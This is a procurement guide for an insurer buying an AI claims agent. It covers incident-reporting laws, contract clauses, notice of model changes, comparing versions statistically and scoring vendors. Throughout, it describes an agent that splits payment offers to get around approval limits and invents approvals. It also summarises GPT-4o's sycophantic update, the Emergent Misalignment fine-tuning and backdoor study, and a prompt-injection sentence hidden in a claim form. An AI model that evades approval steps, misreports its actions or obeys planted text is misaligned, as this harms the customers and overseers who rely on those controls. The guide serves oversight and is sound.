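California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law reserves "catastrophic" for risks such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A false police tip would almost certainly not qualify, and neither would two offers of $4,000. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours, but that report, too, goes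 to an authority.

Both laws also require large developers to publish a safety framework. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the payments news site The Paypers, reports that New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Under SB 53, the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow it. The insurer can read that explanation in an hour, then ask bidder A when its staff last used the procedure, and have bidder B put the same question to its developer.

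A report to California's emergency office doesn't reach the insurer. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and from 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without company names. This confidentiality is reasonable, because a detailed report could help attackers and a company may be franker in private. But the insurer could keep using a model for months without knowing that its developer had reported a serious incident to the state.

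The GSA clause comes closer, because the notice goes to the customer agency. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* gives the deadline as "within 72 hours of a material violation". A private contract should specify whether such a period starts when the violation happens or when someone discovers it.

An earlier draft, from March, had a broader trigger for security problems. According to *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026), a contractor had 72 hours to report any confirmed or suspected security incident to the contracting officer and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. It then had to send daily updates until it had resolved the incident and keep the forensic evidence for at least 90 days. The insurer can usefully copy the word "suspected" and the duty to keep evidence, but daily updates would be excessive for a split car claim.

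### Sixty-three days

Suppose bidder B's agent starts splitting offers on day 0. B finds out on day 60 and tells the insurer on day 63. B has met a 72-hour deadline exactly, but by then the agent has been sending unapproved offers for nine weeks, which at two a week makes 18 offers.

| Time allowed for reporting | Exposure if B finds it on day 60 | Exposure if B finds it on day 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 75 days | 22 days |
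| 72 hours | 63 days | 10 days |
| 24 hours | 61 days | 8 days |

The customer is exposed for the time it takes to detect an incident plus the time it takes to report it. Cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours saves at most two weeks. If detection would otherwise take two months, searching the logs weekly saves more than seven weeks. The insurer is therefore much better off with weekly searches and a 15-day deadline than with a two-month detection delay and a 24-hour deadline. Lawyers tend to negotiate the deadline because every contract has one, but the insurer should put more of its effort into detection.

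The Philadelphia tip followed the same pattern. The police went 81 days without knowing about it, and a deadline of 72 hours after discovery would have shortened that to 75 days.

The insurer can ask each bidder: "For every incident and near miss in the past year, when did it start, when did you find it, how did you find it, and when did you tell the customer?" The longest gap between an incident's start and its discovery is more informative than the average, because an average can hide one incident that ran for five months among twenty that lasted a day. How the vendor found each incident also matters, because a vendor that learned of every one from customers' complaints doesn't really have a monitoring system.

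If a new vendor has had no incidents, the insurer can run a drill during the pilot, with the agreement of one senior person at the vendor. An employee uses a test account to send two $4,000 offers on an invented $8,000 claim and makes them look like the agent's work in the log. If the vendor calls on Thursday about something odd in Tuesday's log, its detection time for that kind of event is two days. If nobody has called after three weeks, the promised round-the-clock monitoring has failed to detect the event or failed to get it reported. The result is probably a best case, because a vendor may do better on an event it has heard about from this customer than on one it hasn't imagined.

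Bidder B adds another step to the reporting chain. If its developer finds a fault in the model and takes 72 hours to tell B, and B takes another 72 hours to tell the insurer, the insurer finds out six days after the fault was discovered. If the developer has no duty to tell B, B may learn of the fault from the press. B can at least promise to watch the developer's public disclosures and explain what they mean for the claims agent. For example, if the agent ran on Haiku 4.5, B should have written to the insurer in October to say whether its product could submit a form without approval.

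### A model clause

A lawyer would need to adapt this draft to the rest of the contract.

> **AI incidents**
>
> 1. **Meaning.** An AI incident is an event in which the Product (a) exceeds its permissions, including by splitting, renaming or delegating an action; (b) gives a person false information about its actions, identity or authority; (c) acts on a system, account or person outside its task; or (d) evades or disables monitoring or an approval step, or tries to. This applies whatever the cause, and whether or not anyone loses data or money.
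> 2. **Detection.** The Vendor shall search the Product's logs for AI incidents at least once a week. It shall record what it searched, which alerts it received, who reviewed them and why they dismissed any.
> 3. **First notice.** The Vendor shall notify the Customer within 72 hours of the first alert, complaint or log review that gives reasonable grounds to suspect an AI incident affecting the Customer. If the incident is continuing, or has reached a claimant or an authority, the limit is 24 hours. The notice shall give the known facts and need not explain the cause.
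> 4. **Review.** Within 30 days of the first notice, the Vendor shall state when the incident began, when and how the Vendor found it, what the Vendor changed and the result of a retest. The Vendor shall correct any error in the first notice.
> 5. **Incidents elsewhere.** Each month, the Vendor shall summarise AI incidents that affected other customers on the same version, without naming them. If the model's developer discloses an incident that could affect the Product, the Vendor shall tell the Customer within 72 hours of learning of it.
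> 6. **Evidence.** The Vendor shall keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days after the review.
> 7. **Termination and breach.** The Customer shall not terminate this contract solely because of an AI incident that the Vendor detected and reported on time, unless the incident caused serious harm. Knowingly withholding a notice is a material breach.

The third and fourth paragraphs separate the facts from the explanation so that a vendor can send a short notice now and a correction later, without having to choose between rushing its analysis and delaying its report. Anthropic wrote in September that its wish to disclose quickly had limited its July analysis, and the July explanation turned out to be wrong. With the tip, it finished the technical review first, and the police waited nine days.

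Vendors will probably resist the monthly summary paragraph most, since other customers' incidents are embarrassing and sometimes confidential. It is also among the most useful. If the agent split payments at another insurer in March, this insurer would rather hear about it in April than discover the same problem itself in June. A vendor with only two other customers may be unable to hide who they are, so it could limit the summary to the type of failure and the fix.

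### Whether strict duties discourage looking

If the deadline starts when a vendor discovers an incident, the vendor can avoid the duty to report by discovering fewer incidents. For example, it could read fewer logs or set its monitor to raise an alert only when something has obviously gone wrong. An honest vendor that looks carefully would send more notices and might lose customers over them. There are also legal risks. ABC News reports that the Hugging Face break-in prompted a lawsuit against OpenAI, and other companies' lawyers are surely aware of it.

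The worry is reasonable, and a stricter deadline alone would make the problem worse. The draft clause partly addresses it by requiring the search as well as the report. A vendor that skips its weekly search is in breach even if nothing went wrong that week, and the insurer can check the search record without waiting for an incident. The deadline also runs from when there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, so an engineer can't postpone it by leaving an alert unopened.

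The candour paragraph reduces the consequences a vendor faces for reporting an incident, but it shouldn't remove them entirely. A vendor that reports the same split payment for the fourth time has been honest but hasn't fixed the problem, and the insurer will want to be able to end the contract. The insurer could limit the protection to the first incident of each kind, or make it depend on a successful retest.

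A vendor could still run a weekly search that it knows is too weak to find much. The insurer can catch some of these cases by searching its own copy of the email log with a simple program that lists every claim where offers of $5,000 or less add up to more than $5,000, and checks for an adjuster's approval. If the insurer finds a split offer and the vendor's record for that week shows a completed search with no alerts, they can work out why the search missed it before the next one runs.

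## Asking how changes to the model are announced and tested

A weekly search might miss a split offer because the product has changed. Suppose bidder B updated its email tool, which now files each offer under a separate reference number instead of the claim's. The search adds up offers by claim, so it still runs on schedule but no longer finds split offers. The insurer approved the version in which the search worked, and the new version has the same name, price and login page.

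An approval given at purchase holds only until the next change that affects behaviour. Most changes are improvements, so the insurer wouldn't want to stop them all. But it needs to hear about them, preferably while it can still use the old version, and to have a way to find out whether the new version behaves worse.

### What can change under the same name

A model change is any alteration of weights, instructions, tools or safeguards that can alter how the product behaves.

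| What changes | Who can change it | Example in the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The developer, or an integrator that fine-tunes the model | An update makes the agent more persistent in finishing tasks |
| Instructions | Usually the integrator, in the hidden system prompt | B adds "resolve every claim within a day" |
| Tools | The integrator, or the insurer's own IT staff | The agent can now pass work to other agents |
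| Safeguards | The developer or the integrator | B loosens a filter that had blocked some genuine offers |

A vendor can also replace the model or send easy claims to a cheaper one. Changing the instructions takes a few minutes and doesn't change the model's name or version, so a customer who tracks only the version would miss it. The insurer can also cause a change, for example by giving the agent access to adjusters' calendars, which show when nobody is around to approve an offer.

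### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The model kept its name but became noticeably more sycophantic, trying too hard to please the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A claims agent with the same fault might agree with an angry claimant that the insurer owes more, or assure an adjuster that a doubtful offer looks fine.

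By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Before release, OpenAI's behaviour tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discourages it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

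The company's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but caused the damage together. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reward the model in training, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. A vendor that tests each change separately could miss a problem like this, so the insurer should ask for tests of the finished version.

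If a customer had asked OpenAI on 23 April whether it tested its updates, the company could have truthfully said yes and described four kinds of test. A more useful question would have been which results could stop a release. At the time, OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress. It has since promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

OpenAI also expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it proactively, and it admits that its release notes contained too little about the changes. It now promises to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations.

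In its own account, OpenAI attributes the flattery to training, but outsiders looked for other causes. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. The insurer doesn't need to settle this, because either cause would have changed the product without changing its name.

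### When the integrator does the training

An integrator can change a model's weights by fine-tuning it, but usually has far fewer people than OpenAI to check what else changed.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a model answering a request for code with insecure code and not mentioning the flaws. They then asked the fine-tuned model open questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. On a set of questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

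The insecure code alone doesn't seem to have caused the wider misbehaviour, which did not appear when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The first model had plausibly learned something general about harming the user that the second had not.

In another experiment, researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The wider misbehaviour also appeared only with that phrase. A hidden rule like this is called a backdoor, and a buyer who doesn't know the phrase could test the model for months without finding it.

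Betley and colleagues deliberately chose harmful data, and B's old claims files are presumably much less harmful. But suppose B fine-tunes its agent on 5,000 past claims so that it writes like an experienced adjuster, and in 200 of them the adjuster split a payment to avoid a manager's approval. B would be teaching the agent the behaviour the insurer is worried about. After fine-tuning, B should test for that behaviour and for behaviour the training wasn't about, such as whether the agent reports its own actions honestly.

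### What "we notify customers" can mean

A vendor that promises to notify customers of changes may have any of these arrangements in mind:

| Arrangement | What the customer gets | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement notice | The date a model stops working, often with a suggested replacement | Whether the replacement behaves differently |
| Version pinning | A fixed version of the model until it retires | Changes to the instructions, tools and safeguards around it |
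| Release notes | A list of new models and features | Often, side effects on behaviour |
| Notice of behavioural change | What changed, why, how the vendor tested it and what got worse | Anything the vendor didn't notice |

The large developers have published retirement policies. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic notified developers on 30 September 2026 that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. Customers who use the models through a cloud platform should check which dates apply to them instead of relying on an email.

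That version was about 14 months old, judging by the date in its name. Anthropic has historically deprecated most models around a year after release. It says this is because the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number available. If B builds on these models, a three-year contract will probably outlast at least two of them.

The policies also change. An older copy of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice and, at launch, a commitment to keep the model available until a stated date at least a year away. A buyer that had planned on six months' notice would now have to manage with two. The insurer should check that B can get enough notice from the developer, then put the notice period it needs in its contract with B.

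OpenAI classes each model as active, deprecated or shut down, and notifies affected customers by email and in its documentation. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that on 2 June 2026 the company gave developers six months' notice that it would remove several older image models, and recommended GPT-Image-2 as the replacement. For at least one of those models, it later recommended either of two newer versions instead. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released these on 4 November, 27 days before the shutdown, so a customer that had spent the summer testing GPT-Image-2 had to decide whether to start again with a newer version.

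An intermediary may give much less notice. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that offers other companies' models, emails customers 14 days before it retires a model, though it may adjust that period for Anthropic and OpenAI models to fit the developer's schedule. The insurer should ask B whether it buys directly from the developer.

Pinning a dated version gives customers more control over when a model changes. The name gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 refers to one dated version, while gpt-5-mini is an alias that the developer can point to a different version. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the alias would still work after the dated version shut down, and which model it would then point to. Every customer of an integrator should want to know this too, because if B's software calls an alias, the claims agent can get a new model without anyone at B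 changing the code.

Pinning a model also preserves its faults, and it only delays the switch to a new model until the pinned one is retired. Bidder C can delay the switch longest because it holds its own copy of the weights.

Release notes are the weakest of the four for this purpose. In its entries for the first week of November 2026, OpenAI announced a cybersecurity model, the two image models and outbound phone calls. These entries are useful to someone building a product, but an adjuster wouldn't learn from them whether an existing agent had become pushier.

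### The GSA clause: notice and overlapping access

GSA's purchasing clause is a good starting point for a notice of behavioural change. Will reports that contractors have seven calendar days to tell the government about any "material change that materially increases" biased output, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or worsens the model's performance or truthfulness. According to Zava, the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and the negative impacts found.

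The seven days run from when the contractor identifies such a change, so the government may hear about it long after it has taken effect. With the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI's tests looked good at launch, so it would have had nothing to report on 24 April. It recognised the problem on 27 April, which would have put the deadline at 4 May, about five days after it had finished restoring the old version. An agency could have used the faulty model the whole time it was deployed, and a notice sent after its withdrawal would still have been on time.

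A vendor that never compares versions may never identify a harmful change, in which case the seven-day period never starts. The vendor also has to judge what counts as material. ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, objected to the June draft's "absolute" wording on material changes.

The insurer can avoid much of this argument by tying the notice to the change itself instead of its effect. B may not know whether a new system prompt makes the agent more likely to split payments, but it knows that it edited the prompt. The contract could require notice before any change to the model version, the agent's tools, a safeguard, or instructions about offers, approvals or deadlines. B could still correct a spelling mistake in the help menu without giving notice.

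A separate term in the clause gives customers time to test. Before a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to provide access to the successor alongside the old model, with documentation. According to Zava, the minimum period is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The March draft, as Crowell & Moring described it, made this access a firm duty, which is stronger than "reasonable efforts." The term probably wouldn't cover a rewritten system prompt, because the model stays the same.

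It also matters who decides that a version is minor. OpenAI thought its April update was subtle. The insurer could ask for 30 days whenever the weights change, whatever the vendor calls the new version.

If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor has five business days to pass on that company's notice, and must make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. Sonnet's notice came on Wednesday 30 September, so B would have had until 7 October to tell the insurer, leaving 54 days before retirement. If B then needed three weeks to adapt its product, the insurer would have had 33 days to test it, which is enough. If a reseller had given 14 days' notice, about a week would have remained, and B might have used all of it to adapt the product.

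The March draft also required a contractor to give 30 days' notice before adding a service provider or materially changing an existing one. An insurer with such a term would learn in advance that B planned to move its agent to another developer's model.

### Comparing two versions

If B gives the insurer a month with both versions of the claims agent, the insurer should run the same claims through each, in the same weeks and with the same settings. It should rerun the old version even if it already has results from the pilot, because the email tool or a filter may have changed since then.

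The insurer does 400 runs with each version. The old one gets around the approval limit four times (1%) and the new one 14 times (3.5%). To see whether this could be chance, the insurer first pools the results, which gives 18 failures in 800 runs, or 2.25%. If both versions really failed at that rate, the standard error of the difference between them would be

√(0.0225 × 0.9775 × 2/400) ≈ 0.0105,

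or about 1.05 percentage points. The observed difference of 2.5 points is 2.4 times as large. Two equally reliable versions would produce a gap at least that wide only about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02), so the new version is probably worse. An exact test, which is safer with so few failures, gives about 3% and leads to the same conclusion.

Suppose the new version fails eight times instead of 14. Its failure rate is still twice the old one, but if the two versions were equally reliable, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in four (p ≈ 0.24). The insurer can't conclude that the new version is worse.

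The insurer can't conclude that the versions are equally good either. If the true rate had doubled from 1% to 2%, a comparison with 400 runs of each version would detect the change only about one time in five. The insurer would need about 2,300 runs per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. A vendor that reports "no significant difference" after 50 runs has learned very little, so the insurer should always ask how many runs were done.

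Fortunately, the number falls quickly when the insurer chooses claims that give the agent a reason to misbehave, because failures are then more common. These are the approximate numbers for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling:

| Failure rate, old version | Failure rate, new version | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 20% | 40% | 80 |

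The figures assume independent runs, so repeats of the same claim don't count in full.

Comparing several behaviours at once also raises the risk of a false alarm. If the insurer tests for deception, gaming a target, exceeding permissions and acting against instructions, there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one will differ between versions at p < 0.05 even though nothing has changed. Before rejecting a new version on one such result, the insurer should repeat that test with new claims.

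Someone should also read the logs of the failures. Four late emails and four invented telephone approvals count the same in a failure rate, but the invented approvals are much worse. If the new version invents approvals and the old one never did, the insurer has a good reason to wait, even if the difference in failure rates isn't statistically significant.

It helps to decide before the test what to do about an unclear result, since B will be keen to switch by the time the results arrive. The insurer could accept the new version but have an adjuster check every offer for the first month. That limits the damage and produces several hundred more cases to count.

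### Questions to ask

The substantive answers here are invented.

| Question | Stock answer | Substantive answer |
|---|---|---|
| List every change to the model, instructions, tools and safeguards in the last six months, with the date you told customers. | We announce all significant updates in our release notes. | Eleven changes: one model, six prompt, three tool, one filter. We told customers about seven. The list is attached. |
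| Which exact model version does the product call, and when does it retire? | We always use the latest and best models. | A dated version from March. The developer hasn't set a retirement date and promises us 60 days' notice. |
| Send the before-and-after test for your last change. | Every release goes through rigorous testing. | Version 3.4 against 3.5, 400 runs each on claims with no reviewer. 9 failures before, 11 after. We could have missed a small rise. |
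| Have you fine-tuned the model, on what data, and what did you test afterwards besides the task? | We customise our AI for the insurance industry. | Yes, on 5,000 closed claims. We removed 140 with split payments, then reran our deception and permissions tests. |
| Which test results would stop an update, and when did one last do so? | Quality is our top priority. | Any rise in unapproved offers. In August we held back a new prompt for nine days. |
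| How quickly can you restore the old version? | Our platform is highly resilient. | 40 minutes for a prompt, as we did on 8 September. About a day for a model, if the developer still offers the old one. |

In the first answer, B admits that it didn't tell its customers about four changes. The insurer should ask which four and why, though they may have been spelling corrections. In the last answer, whether B can restore an old version depends on the developer, so a vendor that promises to restore any version at any time probably hasn't checked the developer's retirement dates.

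The insurer can also ask for the last change notice that the vendor sent. A good one might read like this:

> On 2 April we plan to move the claims agent from version 3.5 to 3.6. The new instructions tell it to close inactive claims sooner. You can use both versions from today, 3 March. We ran each version five times on each of 80 claims with no reviewer available. Version 3.5 got around the approval limit in 6 runs and version 3.6 in 9, a difference too small to show which version is better. Version 3.6 answered 11 of 50 Spanish emails in English, up from 2 with version 3.5, and we haven't fixed that yet.

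This contains everything GSA requires, and it arrives a month before the change instead of a week after someone notices the damage. If B had already run the tests, writing it would take perhaps half an hour.

### Fixes that can't wait

Vendors will object that some changes are too urgent to announce in advance. OpenAI's Sunday-night edit to the system prompt supports this objection. By the company's account, the edit quickly reduced much of the harm, before the full rollback began. Under a strict rule of 30 days' notice, OpenAI would have had to leave the sycophantic model unchanged until 27 May.

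Vendors also have a good security reason not to announce some changes in advance. Suppose vendor B discovers that a sentence hidden in a claim form makes the agent approve the claim. If B warned 200 customers a month before fixing the problem, somebody willing to use the trick would probably hear about it.

But an urgent fix gets less testing than an ordinary one and can easily break something. B might block the hidden sentence by making the agent ignore all text in attachments, including a doctor's letter that a claimant needs it to read, and the insurer's adjusters would want to know about that change on Monday morning.

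A fair compromise is to let the vendor add a restriction immediately, as long as it tells customers within one business day and sends before-and-after test results within two weeks. The vendor can leave the wording of an attack out of the notice and still explain that the agent now treats attachments differently. A change that gives the agent a new tool or removes a safeguard is rarely urgent, so it can wait for the normal notice period.

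Vendors could abuse this exception by calling routine changes emergencies. Buyers could detect that from the list of changes in the first question, if it marks which ones skipped the notice period. Two or three emergency changes a year seem reasonable for a product that reads email from strangers, while 30 would suggest that B releases changes before testing them.

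## Comparing vendors, bargaining and writing the contract

The insurer now has each bidder's answers on evaluation results, testing access, incidents and model changes. The cheapest bidder gave the worst answers, so the insurer has to decide how much more it would pay for better ones. It then needs a contract that holds the winning bidder to its written answers.

### Scoring the answers

Each answer can earn 0 to 3 marks. The insurer should write down the criteria for each mark before anyone opens the bids, because it is easy to be generous to a vendor whose demonstration went well.

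| Request | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Stock answer or no reply | A real result, but only for the model or without the details needed to read it | Dated results for the product, with runs and scoring method | Also covers the buyer's own case, with a failure, its fix and the retest |
| Testing access | Refusal or no reply | A demonstration, or an endpoint for the bare model | The whole product with the buyer's settings, but no logs | Also logs, and written permission that the developer has confirmed |
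| Incidents | "None", with no account of monitoring | A written procedure, without dates or records | Dated incidents or near misses, and how the vendor found them | Also alert records, and a duty to search and report |
| Model changes | Stock answer or no reply | The current version, and a promise to announce updates | A dated list of past changes, and notice of new models | Also notice of new instructions and tools, and time with both versions |

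Two people should score every answer separately and then discuss where their scores differ. If their scores for an answer are two marks apart, one of them has probably missed an attachment.

| Request | Bidder A | Bidder B | Bidder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | 3: tested its claims agent with no adjuster, fixed a fault and retested | 1: "12 failures in 400 tests", with no breakdown | 1: marked the relevant pages of the publisher's results, but ran no tests |
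| Testing access | 1: offers only a model endpoint | 3: two test accounts, next-day logs and the developer's permission | 0: no reply |
| Incidents | 3: dated near misses and alert records, and accepts the reporting clause | 1: a response plan | 0: "We have had none" |
| Model changes | 2: a list of changes and 60 days' notice of new models, but no notice of new instructions | 3: notice of every relevant change and a month with both versions | 1: names its version and promises to announce updates |
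| Total out of 12 | 9 (75%) | 8 (66.7%) | 2 (16.7%) |

Here B sent only the headline figure for its evaluation results. The detailed reply imagined in an earlier section would have earned it a 3.

Suppose C charges $120,000 a year, B $200,000 and A $240,000. A common formula divides the lowest price by each vendor's price and multiplies by 100, so C gets 100 points, B gets 60 and A gets 50. If price counts for 60% of the total, B's total is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 66.7 = 62.7. The table shows the totals for this weight and two others.

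| Weight of price | Bidder A | Bidder B | Bidder C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65.0 | 64.0 | 50.0 | A |
| 50% | 62.5 | 63.3 | 58.3 | B |
| 60% | 60.0 | 62.7 | 66.7 | C |

Any of the three vendors can win, depending on the weight given to price. B leads only when price counts for about 45% to 56% of the score, and few people at the insurer could explain why it should count for 50% rather than 60%.

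At 60%, the insurer would buy from a vendor that ignored its request for testing access and didn't say what it monitors. A weighted total lets a low price make up for any weakness. This is fine for a clumsy interface, because staff can put up with one to save money. But a 0 for access means the insurer can't find out how the agent treats its approval limit, and a discount doesn't help with that. Unapproved offers could also wipe out the saving. If C's agent sent two a week, and each cost $800 more than an adjuster would have agreed to, the insurer would lose $83,200 a year, slightly more than the $80,000 it saved by not choosing B.

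The insurer can avoid this by requiring at least 1 mark on every request. C then drops out however heavily price is weighted, and B wins by 62.7 to 60. Minimum requirements suit anything a buyer would refuse to do without at any price, and the buyer can then use weights to compare the bidders that meet them.

A minimum of 2 on every request would have eliminated all three bidders. C could meet a minimum of 1 with two weeks' work, by setting up a demonstration and writing an incident procedure. It would then have 4 marks out of 12 and a total of 73.3, and would win the contract. That is a reasonable result for a tool that drafts emails for staff to send. For an agent that sends them itself, the insurer should set a higher minimum on at least one request and publish it in the request for proposals, so that bidders know what they have to do.

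B also won despite two weak answers. The insurer should ask for the breakdown of those 400 tests and for B's agreement to the incident clause before signing, while A is still a realistic alternative.

### Making an answer enforceable

An answer in an email or a bid document may have no force once the parties sign, because many standard contracts contain an entire agreement clause, under which the signed documents replace everything the parties told each other earlier. The insurer should therefore attach B's answers to the contract as a schedule and call them representations, which are statements of fact that one party makes to persuade the other to sign. If a representation is false, the insurer may be able to cancel the contract or claim damages. Lawyers often add a warranty, a promise in the contract that the statement is true, because this can make damages easier to claim. The details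 vary between countries.

A vendor's answer is worth attaching to the contract only if it is specific. Nobody could prove in court that "safety is central to everything we do" was false, but whether Vendor B ran 400 tests on version 3.4 is a question of fact. Asking for evidence therefore helps with the contract as well as with comparing vendors, because it gets specific answers.

B will refuse to promise that its agent will never split an offer, and would be foolish to agree. It would be fairer for B to vouch for what it has done and what it knows, and for the parties to agree on a test of the agent's future behaviour. For example, the agent might fail if it works around the limit in more than three of 60 runs with no adjuster available. An agent that does this in 1% of such runs on average would fail the test by bad luck about once in 300 attempts, while one that does it in 10% would fail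 about six times in seven.

A lawyer would need to adapt this draft:

> **The Vendor's answers**
>
> 1. **Status.** The Vendor represents and warrants that its answers in Schedule 1 are accurate and not misleading on the date of signing. Where Schedule 1 attributes an answer to another company, the Vendor warrants only that it has passed it on accurately and has no reason to think it wrong.
> 2. **Correction.** If the Vendor learns that an answer was wrong or is no longer true, it shall send a corrected answer within five business days and state when the old one stopped being true.
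> 3. **Repeat tests.** The Customer may run its test claims every quarter and after any model change. If the Product works around an approval limit in more than three of 60 runs, the Vendor shall correct the fault within 30 days and allow a retest on new claims.
> 4. **Suspension.** The Customer may switch off any affected function until the Vendor has corrected the fault, and shall pay a proportionately lower fee.
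> 5. **Termination.** The Customer may terminate and recover prepaid fees if the Vendor knowingly gave a false answer, withheld a correction or failed the retest, or if a corrected answer no longer meets a minimum requirement of the original tender. The Vendor shall keep the Product available for 90 days afterwards if the Customer asks.
> 6. **Precedence.** This clause overrides the Vendor's standard terms, including any that a user accepts online.

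The second paragraph matters because honest answers go out of date. If B's answer names a model version from March and B changes the model in September, the schedule becomes wrong. B can correct it with a short email and is in breach only if it doesn't send one.

The insurer will probably use suspension more often than termination, because someone would still have to handle claims after the contract ended. If the insurer suspends only the email function, the agent can keep reading files and drafting offers while B works on the fault.

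Damages may not cover the insurer's full loss because contracts often cap the vendor's liability, for instance at one year's fees. If unapproved offers cost the insurer $300,000 and B's cap is $200,000, the insurer bears the other $100,000 and must prove its loss to recover the rest. It could ask for a higher cap, or no cap, for cases where B knew an answer was false.

### Duties that depend on the developer

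Some of B's promises depend on the developer, which won't sign this contract. B can try to pass its duties on to the developer, as the GSA clause requires prime contractors to do, but B is a small customer and may well be buying on terms it can't change.

The insurer should therefore go through the duties one at a time. If the developer has made B a matching promise, B can pass it on. For example, if the developer gives B 60 days' notice before retiring a model, B can promise to forward that notice within five business days. Where the developer has promised nothing, B can still promise to ask, to report a refusal, and to watch the developer's public disclosures. B should accept responsibility for the finished product's behaviour, whatever the cause, because it chose the model and can add a block to the email tool without anyone's permission.

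B may object that this makes it pay for another company's mistakes, and to some extent it does. But B can test the model before using it, replace it if necessary and build the cost into its price, while the insurer can do none of this. A fair compromise is to cap B's liability for faults that began with the developer, but still require B to fix the product or let the insurer leave the contract.

### When the standard terms can't change

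Vendors will often tell a buyer spending $5,000 a year that the terms are the same for everyone. The buyer can still ask for a one-page order form or side letter that contains the vendor's answers and takes precedence over the standard terms. Some vendors that never edit their main contract will sign one, because their lawyers have less to read.

If the vendor refuses that too, the buyer should treat its standard terms as part of its answer. A vendor might write that it gives 30 days' notice of model changes while its terms let it change the service at any time without notice. The buyer should then assume the terms will apply and lower the vendor's mark for model changes.

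The buyer can then reduce what it stands to lose. It can sign for a month or a year instead of three years, keep dated copies of every answer, and avoid building other systems around the product. It can also restrict the agent with its own controls. For instance, the insurer would depend much less on B's promises if it set an approval limit per claim instead of per email. A buyer that can't get useful terms or set such limits should probably use the product only for drafting, or not buy it.

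### Whether buyers have leverage

B will probably agree to much of this, because $200,000 a year matters to a small company. The developer whose model B uses would hardly notice if the insurer went elsewhere. Customers may therefore have some influence over integrators and almost none over the companies that train the models.

Buyers can increase their influence by asking for the same things. If a proper test costs B $30,000, it may not be worth running for one customer but almost certainly is if ten ask for it. Shared forms such as HECVAT and the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet make this easier. Several insurers could also agree on a common set of misbehaviour tests, though a lawyer should check that competitors may coordinate this way.

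Large public buyers can go further, because what vendors produce to meet their requirements often exists afterwards for other customers to request. Legislators may also help. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described a proposal to require the secretary of defense to create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. But even a very large buyer has to compromise. GSA narrowed its purchasing clause considerably after contractors objected, although it kept the right to test.

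The market limits buyers in two ways. First, there are only a few frontier developers, and nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index run on three families of models. A customer that dislikes one developer's answers can try the other two, but they may answer similarly. Second, cheap open-weight models let a vendor like C undercut vendors that pay for testing. If most customers weight price at 60% and set no minimum requirements, B will learn that its testing loses it business.

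Another argument is that customers have no commercial reason to care about the gravest risks. A precaution that lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a million is worth $1 million to the world. If the insurer would bear one ten-thousandth of the damage, the precaution is worth $100 to the insurer, which won't pay $5,000 more for a model that has it. The rest of the benefit goes to people outside the sale, as it does when a company cuts its carbon emissions. The insurer would also get its $100 benefit if somebody else paid for the precaution.

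This argument is right about disasters, but many behaviours that could contribute to one also cost customers money in ordinary use, such as an agent ignoring a spending limit or running unauthorised jobs on a company's computers. A developer can therefore use training its models to respect restrictions as a selling point. But what customers will pay for only partly overlaps with what helps prevent disasters. B can satisfy the insurer by blocking split payments in the email tool without changing the model's general tendency. Customers also have little reason to reward a developer for publishing safety research that its competitors can use for free.

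There seems to be no publicly documented case of a frontier developer improving its alignment testing or training because a customer asked. It may have happened without becoming public, since such negotiations are usually confidential. The Intercept had to sue to get the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Until someone documents a case, the insurer should expect its questions to improve its choice of vendor and perhaps B's product, but should not count on them to influence B's developer.

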